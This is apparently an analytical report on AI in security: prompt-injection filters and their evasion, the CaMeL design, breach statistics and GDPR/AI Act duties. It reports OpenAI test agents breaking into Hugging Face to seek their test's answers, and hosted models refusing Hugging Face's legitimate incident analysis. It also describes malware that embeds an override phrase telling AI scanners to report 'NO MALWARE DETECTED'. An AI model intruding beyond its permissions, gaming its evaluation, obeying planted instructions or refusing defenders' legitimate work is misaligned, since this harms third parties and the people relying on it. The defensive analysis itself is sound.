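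In the model card for Privacy Filter, its trained detector of personal data, OpenAI (2026) describes testing the tool on phonetic spelling and inserted line breaks. Some of the errors were false alarms. The detector could mistake phonetic alphabet words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", or pieces of a web address split over several lines, for people's names. A tool tuned to catch disguised data may therefore flag more harmless text, a trade-off that antivirus and phishing detectors also face.

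*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared pattern-based, neural and language-model detectors of personal data, all of which typically score above 90% on the F1 measure in standard tests. When the context or formatting changed, each failed for a different reason, and none was best overall. Presidio, which uses patterns, found every US social security number and internet address, while the language model missed some. These results support running different kinds of detector together, though the paper did not test detectors against a determined insider.

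For *DataSIR*, Mo, Liu and colleagues built a collection of sensitive data in disguised formats because existing collections did not cover such changes well. They write that data loss prevention (DLP) technology lags behind evasion techniques. That is plausible, but the lack of public results makes it hard to say how far behind it is. A buyer can get a partial answer by testing a product on invented records, first in their normal form and then altered in a few obvious ways.

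### The dispute over injection filters

Many vendors now offer classifiers that, like the one in Copilot, try to spot injected instructions, generally as one layer of defense among several. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls such classifiers at best a safety net for known attacks, like the firewalls that protect badly written websites. After EchoLeak, Microsoft told Goldman that it was adding further "defense-in-depth measures".

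*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on these filters. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 published defences it tested more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the 12 were filters of this kind. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

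Those percentages apply to a well-informed attacker, because the automated attacks on filters could see the filter's verdict and confidence score, which somebody emailing a stranger's Copilot cannot. However, the study also included a contest in which more than 500 people produced 123 successful injections against the filters even in the strictest setting. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier through wording alone. The phishing pages that evade detectors likewise suggest that attackers often need only a little ingenuity.

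Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections don't look harmful. One read like a company policy on record-keeping. A filter can't block such text without also blocking a lot of genuine business mail, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences did. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. They still call filters a "useful—but limited" component, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Red Hat takes a similar view. Nasr and colleagues mostly disagree with anyone who treats a low failure rate on a fixed list of old attacks as evidence that confidential data is safe.

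In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts what text comes next. David C concludes that there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

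He draws on an older idea, the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its special privileges by someone who lacks them. Developers can usually repair such a program, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks an organisation should assume that prompt injection will sometimes work and limit the damage. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

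This argument concerns how today's models work and doesn't rule out a better future model. Gruss pointed to research on models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably, and thought a new design might solve the problem. But the results of such attempts so far support the NCSC. Reddy and Gujral suggest that marking external text with special tags, and telling the model never to obey anything inside them, could have blocked EchoLeak. Such tags don't force the model to comply, however. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a well-known defence that also uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

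### Limiting what the assistant can read and send

The alternative is to restrict the assistant with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Removing any one of Willison's three conditions breaks the attack, so the software can block the assistant's access to private data, to text from strangers, or to any means of sending data out.

*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview feature from August 2026 that lets administrators stop Copilot from basing answers on external or untrusted emails. This would have blocked EchoLeak at its first step, however cleverly the attacker had worded the email. But Copilot would then be unable to summarise emails from customers. The feature is off by default, so organisations have to turn it on. It also does nothing about hostile text that arrives some other way,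 such as in a supplier's document that an employee has saved to a shared folder.

David C endorses a more general rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do, and could not open internal files until it had discarded the email. The rule is simple and strong, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that one person who proposed such a rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of an office assistant's value lies in combining outside messages with internal files, as when an employee asks it to use those files to answer a customer's question.

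Researchers have tried to keep more of that usefulness. David C lists work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), among the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, splits the assistant's work between two models:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, as a short computer program.
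2. A second model reads the emails and documents, but can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the organisation's rules. It could refuse, for example, to send text from an internal file to an outside address.

With the CaMeL defence, an instruction hidden in an email can't change the assistant's plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks such as handling email and booking travel, an assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one.

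Seven percentage points is a small loss for keeping confidential data in, and far less than the phrase "massively limit" suggests. The loss may be larger in an office, however. The benchmark's tasks have clear goals, so a model can often plan them before it has read anything, whereas an employee might ask Copilot to go through the morning's mail and deal with whatever needs doing. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If users have to approve actions too often, they will start approving without reading, just as they ignore false alarms. The design also doesn't protect the content of an answer, so an email containing false information can still lead to a misleading summary.

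Fixed limits can also fail. EchoLeak got through gaps in both link redaction and the list of approved sites, and a coding error disabled the exclusion of labelled emails for two folders. But once the gap in link redaction was found, Microsoft could make its filter recognise the form of link it had missed, and no rewording of an email would reopen that gap, whereas a classifier that has learned to catch one wording can still miss the next. A fixed limit also gives an organisation something definite to test, while a classifier's performance on last year's attacks is a poor guide to how it will do on next year's.

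In practice the two approaches depend on each other, because a rule can keep sensitive files away from an assistant only if those files have been identified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI assistants, which would exclude files and emails that Purview has classified as sensitive even if nobody has labelled them. The control, which Microsoft expects to release in January 2027, should protect the many documents that employees never label. However, a file the classifier misses will stay open to the assistant, and there is little public evidence on how often that happens.

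## AI models as security analysts during an attack

Security teams now give language models work that junior analysts used to do, such as sorting alerts, reading logs and judging whether code is malicious. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, relied on them in July 2026 when AI agents broke into its systems. A language model helped detect the intrusion, and others reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions within hours. But the commercial models that the company tried first refused to process the evidence, because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

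### The break-in from the defender's side

The intruders were OpenAI test agents looking for the answers to their own test, which Hugging Face did not know when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset. According to a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one flaw exposed the contents of files on the server that processed the dataset, including passwords and access tokens. A second flaw let the agents run their own code there. They then collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several internal groups of servers.

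The table shows how many actions Hugging Face recovered for each day, as listed in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and the network |
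| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the time inside Hugging Face's own systems at about two and a half days, from 11 July until the company cut off access on 13 July. The disclosure gives no time for the first alert, so the agents could have been inside undetected for at most about two and a half days. About two-thirds of the recovered actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this did not happen reliably before.

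The agents opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. They also read records of search queries. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that they extracted three partial datasets. Both counts can be right if the agents opened more datasets than they copied. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It replaced the exposed credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

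The small loss is weak evidence of how well the defences worked, because the agents were looking only for the test answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder with the same credentials who wanted customer data could probably have taken far more.

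The safeguards that failed were mostly ordinary. The SC Media commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* lists unsafe processing of data, exposed cloud information, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. A better classifier would not have fixed any of these. Shorter-lived credentials with narrower rights would have limited what the agents could reach, whether or not anyone had noticed the agents.

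### How weak signals became an alarm

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security alerts. The company says that linking several signals exposed the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes in an article for the training organisation SANS that each early probe was too weak on its own to pass the threshold for calling in a person.

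Combining signals helps because intrusions are rare and a single odd event is weak evidence of one. Suppose an intrusion is under way in one hour out of 10,000, and each of several odd events is ten times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. One such event raises the odds to about 1 in 1,000, which is too low to justify waking an analyst. Four independent events bring the odds to about even, and a fifth makes an intrusion ten times as likely as not. In practice the events are rarely independent, since a faulty software update can cause several at once. Someone has to judge whether they are related, and a language model can do this across records that have no common format.

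The agents made that judgement harder by working from many short-lived environments, so their actions did not all come from one address. The model still helped to find them, but one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Hugging Face does not report how many alerts its system raises on an ordinary day, how many of those are false alarms, or how many intrusions it has missed.

Lee recommends planting fake passwords and fake servers as a complement. Staff have no legitimate reason to use a fake password, so almost every alert it triggers is real, even when intrusions are rare. This gives defenders the high precision that statistical detectors struggle to reach. He also argues that AI agents cannot easily tell a decoy from the real thing, but a decoy works only if the intruder happens to touch it.

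### Rebuilding the attack from 17,000 actions

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it had to find out what the intruding agents had touched. Reviewing the 17,613 actions at one minute each would take one person about 294 hours, or 37 working days. The company instead ran analysis agents built on language models over the log. They reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

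The company also had unusually good evidence. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside server they were using as a base. It could then check the models' reading by matching the commands in those logs against its own systems' records. The models deciphered most of the instructions the agents had encrypted. Many victims have only their own records, which are often incomplete, and would probably get a less reliable account from the same models.

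Although the analysis was fast, the first account still needed corrections. Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, two weeks after the intrusion ended. It later corrected its wording on how long the intrusion had lasted. Forlini reports that it also clarified that Modal Labs, a company whose customer had left a server open to the agents, had not itself been compromised. Early summaries by others were even less accurate. Help Net Security describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity, but the daily counts peak on the third of five days and are lowest on the last.

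The agents also left confusing evidence of a kind that human intruders rarely leave. The log contained their running commentary, along with pieces of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer. The team could not distinguish this test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee thinks rebuilding is the right general policy, because a reconstructed attack path may be partly imaginary. He is referring to the agents' false traces, but a model reading the log can also make mistakes. Its timeline is useful for deciding where to look first, but even a fluent one is weak evidence that a server is clean.

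### How accurate AI analysts are

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a language model that examines suspicious programs on its own. It uses standard reverse-engineering tools to work out what each part of a program does, records its evidence, and then gives a verdict. In a test on Windows drivers (programs that control hardware), 98% of the files it flagged as malicious were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious files.

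A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. The system was right about 89% of the files it flagged as malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. These figures imply that somewhat more than half of the files were malicious. If only 5% of a queue were malicious, the same system would flag 13 malicious files and 38 harmless ones in every thousand files, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

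The 26% detection rate is still useful, because each file the system finds saves an expert some work, and nothing else had resolved these files. It would be dangerous if nobody checked the system's "harmless" verdicts. Both tests date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Neither test included programs written to mislead this system, so the results show its average accuracy, not its accuracy under attack.

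The system's written evidence is an advantage over Cylance's antivirus model, which produced a score that outsiders could explain only by reverse-engineering the product. When the system flags a program for stealing passwords, an expert can read the reasons and check them against the code. Missed threats are harder to catch this way, because the system gives a convincing but wrong explanation of why the program is harmless, and an expert with a long queue has little reason to open the report.

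### When the provider refuses the work

Hugging Face first sent its log to leading models through their makers' commercial services. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked a large part of the work, because analysing the attack meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk.

A safeguard that judges only the text of a request can't reliably tell attackers from victims. An attacker may submit a malicious command to get help improving it, and a victim may submit the same command to find out what it did. If the text is identical, the safeguard gives both requests the same score, and any threshold blocks both or neither. The wording around the command helps a little, but an attacker can claim to be a victim. The refusal Hugging Face received was a false positive from someone else's filter, and Hugging Face could not change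 the threshold. The intruding agents did not have this problem because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, and Lee stresses the testing because requesting an exception from a provider takes too long during an attack.

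Refusals also affect routine work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a newsletter, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses. Delay does less harm in these cases than during a break-in, but an organisation that gets used to such refusals may stop scanning.

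Providers can reduce the problem by finding out who is asking, which the text of a request does not show. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their models with the strongest security skills for members of trusted-access programmes. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. A small company that had never applied would also lack access when it needed help. Membership also does not keep evidence in-house.

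The refusals quickly became part of a larger argument over open-weight models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open security tools and cited the incident in support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but disputed that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a given model raises the risk.

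The incident supports a narrower claim than Nvidia's. Defenders need a capable model that will process attack evidence, and in July 2026 an open model met that need. But the refusals affected the analysis, after Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. Without GLM-5.2, the team would have worked more slowly, which is serious, but it would not have been defenceless. The case also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, since attackers can download the same model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

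### Malware that addresses the analyst

A language model that examines a malicious program reads text the attacker wrote, which leaves it open to prompt injection, as the office assistant was in EchoLeak. *In the Wild* (2025), a June report from the security firm Check Point, describes what the firm believed was the first malware to try this. The program, which had been uploaded to VirusTotal that month, contained a passage in plain English that told any AI reading it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

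Check Point gave the malware to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions written in it. The malware seemed unfinished, and Check Point treated it as an experiment or an early component. The failure of one clumsy passage against two models is weak evidence that the method is harmless, just as Cylance blocking one file was weak evidence that it would block the next.

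Koi Security's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* (2025) describes a later, real-world case, a malicious JavaScript package that imitated a popular programming tool and collected passwords and tokens from developers' computers. Its code contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate and had been tested. The sentence had no effect when the program ran, so its only plausible audience was an AI scanner. Koi found the package anyway, and there is no evidence that the sentence fooled any scanner.

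Researchers have had much more success than these two authors. In the poisoned knowledge base test described earlier, an altered entry often changed the model's verdict when the model read only that entry, but rarely when it read five entries. Program analysis is closer to the single-entry case, because nearly everything the model reads comes from one attacker. A log mixes the attacker's words with records from the defender's systems, so contradictions are easier to spot. Even so, an attacker could have placed instructions for an AI among the thousands of commands that Hugging Face's models read.

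An attacker who knows which model the defender uses can also test attacks on it in advance. An open-weight model lets the defender avoid refusals, but the attacker can download the same model and try different wordings offline until one works, as Gmail's attackers could with the public version of Magika. A hosted model is harder to probe in bulk because its provider can notice and close the account. The defender can reduce the risk by not announcing which model it uses and by changing the model's instructions, although neither is a strong protection. Hugging Face had good reason to name GLM-5.2, since doing so helped other defenders, but it would be safer to use a different model next time.

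### What to let the model decide

An analyst model can follow an unfamiliar attack from one system to another and explain what an encrypted command did, which fixed classifiers can't do because they are limited to the features their developers chose. But text in a file can cause an analyst model to follow a new instruction, while it can only affect a classifier's score. The consequences depend on what the model is allowed to do with its verdict.

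The safest arrangement resembles Microsoft's monotonic models, which extra material can never make less suspicious. The language model may raise the priority of an alert but never lower it:

final priority = max(priority from the detector, priority from the language model)

With this rule, an instruction to call a program harmless has no effect if the detector has already flagged the program, but it can still hide a threat that only the language model would have caught. The rule also removes the main reason for buying such a tool, which is to reduce the number of alerts people must read.

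In the earlier example, a tool produced about 1,099 alarms a day, of which 99 were real, and checking them all took 183 hours. Suppose a language model closes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. Staff then have about 194 alarms to check, which takes 32 hours, but they miss about five real threats a day. An attacker who finds wording that reliably makes the model close alarms can increase that number at will.

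An organisation that can't spare 183 hours a day will accept some of that risk, and some threats would have gone unnoticed in the original queue too. It can limit the damage by having people recheck a random sample of the alerts the model closed. Checking one in twenty would take about seven and a half hours a day in this example and would miss any particular threat 95% of the time. But if an attacker used the same wording to close 20 real alerts, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, and the person who opened it would find the attacker's message to the model still in the file.

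## Missed alarms, data breaches and the duty to protect

The main breach statistics record how intruders got in and what the breach cost, but not whether a detection tool examined the attack and let it through, so they do not show how much data attackers have stolen by fooling these tools. Investigations of individual breaches give more detail, but one of the fullest describes a slow response to an alarm rather than a missed attack. In March 2023, security software at Capita, a British outsourcing company, raised an alarm within minutes of an infection, but staff took more than two days to isolate the computer. The attackers later copied the records of 6,656,037 people.

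### Capita's 58-hour delay

Capita administers pensions, recruits staff and manages documents for other organisations. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company in October 2025 and reconstructed the timeline of the attack in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

| Time (March 2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious script |
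| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A further alert tells the security team that it has missed its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attackers log in with an administrator's account that controls the wider network |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The software detects malware collecting passwords from the infected computer's browsers |
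| 24 March, 18:07 | Staff isolate the computer |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attackers begin copying data out |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attackers begin deploying ransomware and resetting passwords |

The alert was clear. It used phrases such as "Privilege Escalation", identified the computer and referred the analyst to written instructions. It had the second-highest of four priority levels, and Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. Capita took 58 hours and 7 minutes to respond to this one, but a test of detection rates would have counted the alert as a success.

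Capita often had only one analyst on shift. From November 2022 to March 2023 it met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts each month, and for only 19% in January. Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. The daily number was double the average in March, but the ICO pointed out that the team did even worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. The published notice omits the number of alerts, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms.

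The endpoint detection and response tool, made by Trellix, also fell short. It found QakBot and Cobalt Strike, two programs that often precede ransomware, and the ICO thought that a correctly configured tool would then have raised the alert to the highest priority. Capita argued that the tool had stopped the malicious script immediately. The ICO found that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this, and that the script had still run long enough to download both programs.

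A person still had to cut the computer off from the network. Automatic isolation would have been faster, but every false alarm would have interrupted somebody's work. That interruption is minor for one laptop but could be serious for a server that hundreds of people depend on.

The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have prevented the theft. This is plausible because the attackers needed more than four hours to reach the administrator's account. Capita had another opportunity when it isolated the first computer, almost five days before the attackers began copying data, but the regulator could not establish whether staff checked the rest of the network at that point.

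Capita's other main failing was that it had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers. When someone logs in to a Windows computer, the computer keeps a scrambled form of the password in memory, which an intruder can use to impersonate that account. Organisations use tiers so that an intruder on an ordinary laptop cannot obtain credentials for the most important servers. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita had been warned about this weakness at least three times. Tiered accounts would have hindered the attackers even if the software had missed the malware.

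The ICO proposed a fine of £45 million. After hearing from Capita, it settled for £14 million, or about £2.10 for each person affected. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, so no court has tested the ICO's reasoning.

### How intruders got in

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes the most extensive figures on how breaches begin. Its 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, reported by almost a hundred contributors such as investigators, police forces and insurers. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), intruders most often got in by exploiting a software flaw (31%). Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or guessed credentials for 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, for 6%.

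Software flaws overtook credential abuse this year. Security Point Break (2026) notes that credential abuse fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Even with pretexting added back, credential abuse's share would be only 19%.

The 16% for phishing doesn't measure how often mail filters and phishing detectors fail. Some of those organisations may have had no such tool, and some messages arrived by phone or text, which mail filters don't check. In other cases a tool may have warned a user who continued anyway. Attackers could also have fooled detectors in more than 16% of breaches, because malware scanners and network monitors can miss them once they are inside. Ransomware featured in 48% of breaches, and in each the attackers probably had to run a program that security software could have recognised.

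Verizon's classification cannot separate these possibilities because none of its seven kinds of action, which include hacking, malware, social manipulation and error, covers a detector's wrong result. In these figures, Capita would look much like a company whose antivirus software had labeled the malware harmless.

The statistics also leave out the most successful evasions, because no investigator reports a theft that neither the detector nor anyone else noticed. Verizon's data on employees who upload company material to unauthorised AI services has the same gap. Verizon ranks these uploads as the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data-loss-prevention records, but those records contain only what the tools caught.

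Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Repairing a flaw closes it to attackers whether or not a detector would have recognised the attack.

### What breaches cost with and without security AI

For the latest edition of an annual study sponsored by IBM, the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. *Policy without control* (2026), from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, reports how organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security compared with those that used none.

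| Use of AI and automation in security | Average cost of a breach | Average time to find and contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive (36% of organisations) | $4.00 million | 215 days |
| None | $5.93 million | 280 days |

The difference is $1.93 million and 65 days. The study does not support the wording IBM (2026) uses in its press release, that companies using these tools "cut breach costs by an average of almost $2 million", or its description elsewhere of the tools as "delivering" that saving.

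About a quarter of the organisations used no security AI, so the roughly two-fifths that made limited use of it must have averaged about $5.3 million. Costs therefore fall as use rises. This could be because the tools work, but it could also be because well-run organisations both buy more tools and handle breaches better.

A simple example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, whose breaches cost $4 million each, and 100 badly run ones, whose breaches cost $6 million each. The tool makes no difference to anybody's costs, but 80 of the well-run companies have bought it and only 20 of the others have. The average cost is then

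- with the tool: (80 × 4 + 20 × 6) / 100 = $4.4 million
- without it: (20 × 4 + 80 × 6) / 100 = $5.6 million

A useless tool appears to save $1.2 million per breach, more than half the $1.93 million gap in IBM's figures. The real tools probably do help, since finding an intruder sooner limits what the intruder can take, but the study can't show how much of the gap comes from them. ComplexDiscovery makes the same objection, that the study does not control for how mature an organisation's security programme is.

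The costs are estimates. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewees marked each cost on a number line and the researchers partly extrapolated the totals. The sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and the researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs. They also think the sample leans towards organisations with more developed security. ComplexDiscovery reports similar limits for 2026. The 2025 edition excluded very small and very large breaches, so it would have left out one the size of Capita's, which was about 58 times as large as the largest it included (113,620 records).

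Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach. The study therefore leaves out attacks that a tool stopped completely, and stopping them may be the tool's greatest benefit. It also leaves out organisations that never discovered a theft because attackers evaded their tools so thoroughly. These omissions bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

IBM, which analyses and publishes the results, also sells security automation. ComplexDiscovery notes that this doesn't make the data wrong. The commercial interest is a better reason to distrust the causal wording than the numbers. A more convincing test would introduce a tool in randomly chosen offices of one large company and compare how quickly offices with and without it contained intrusions.

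### Attacks that use AI and attacks that fool it

IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", 56% more than the previous year. ComplexDiscovery gives their average cost as $6.04 million, compared with $5.03 million for malicious attacks without AI. It classes 45% of the AI-enabled attacks as impersonation, including deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video), 19% as malware written with AI's help and 17% as AI-generated phishing.

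These figures cover attackers who used AI and don't measure how often attackers defeated an AI detector. A caller imitating a finance director's voice may never encounter a detector. The figures also depend on victims' judgement of whether AI was involved. Another 11% of organisations that suffered a malicious attack could not tell, and some of those that gave a definite answer were probably guessing, since a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

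IBM's "model evasion" category comes closer. These incidents cost $4.72 million on average, slightly less than the overall average, while prompt injection incidents cost $5.89 million. But both categories cover attacks on AI systems in general, from customer chatbots to fraud checks, so the figures aren't specific to security tools.

### Security appropriate to the risk

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in almost identical form after Brexit, requires organisations to protect personal data with technical and organisational measures that provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". Organisations must consider the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data and the possible harm to people, but they are not required to prevent every breach. Where appropriate, the measures include the ability to keep systems confidential and resilient,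 and a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work.

A successful attack is not automatically a violation of data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, but it also held that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. UK courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

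It is unclear whether any regulator has yet ruled on a case where an organisation relied on a machine-learning detector and lost data because an attacker evaded it. The ICO's Capita decision doesn't settle how a regulator would treat such a case, because Capita's software did raise the alarm, but the ICO's reasoning suggests what a regulator would examine.

The ICO gave Capita little credit for owning a good tool. It held that the law required "not just a suitable alert system" but also effective measures for responding to alerts in reasonable time. It found a separate violation in the lack of tiered administrator accounts, which it dated from May 2018, while it dated the poor response to alerts only from September 2022. If the malware had evaded Capita's software, the company might have had a better defence on the alerts, but it would still have had to explain why one infected laptop gave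 access to the whole network.

Capita objected that its one-hour target was an internal ambition, not a legal obligation, and that the ICO had exceeded its powers by using it. The ICO replied that it has to consider how an organisation's measures work in practice. Companies may be tempted to set lax targets if missing ambitious ones counts against them. The ICO reduced that incentive by also comparing Capita with 16 commercial monitoring services, whose target times for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

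The reference to the state of the art should matter a great deal for detectors that attackers can study. A company that lost data in July 2019 because criminals had padded malware to get past Cylance could reasonably argue that few people knew of the weakness. If the same breach happened a year later and the company had not installed the update, its case would be much weaker, and by then it would also have had official advice not to depend on a single layer of defence. A vendor's average accuracy figure is also poor evidence of regular testing if nobody has tested the tool against an attacker who adapts.

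An organisation that buys security from a supplier keeps some of the duty to protect data. Article 32 binds both the organisation that decides how to use personal data and any supplier that processes the data on its behalf. Capita Pension Solutions, which was responsible for £6 million of the fine, was such a supplier to more than 600 organisations, 325 of which were affected. The ICO noted that those clients have security obligations of their own. Responsibility is harder to divide when customers could have done little, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot.

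### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers adversarial examples, which the GDPR never mentions. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The obligation falls mainly on the company that develops the system, whereas the GDPR's falls on those who handle the data.

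Most machine-learning security tools are not high-risk systems under the Act. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and safety components of critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, does not treat components intended solely for cybersecurity, such as a power company's malware scanner, as safety components. Recitals are not binding, though courts use them to interpret the law.

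Some security tools could still count as high-risk because of how they affect people. Annex III includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a product that scores individual employees for signs of data theft might qualify, while one that scans their attachments probably would not. AI that decides who gets a loan is also high-risk, so its developer will have to protect it from manipulation, though the developer of the bank's spam filter has no equivalent obligation.

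These requirements do not apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The GDPR already applies, so an employer using such a monitoring product must protect the personal data it collects.
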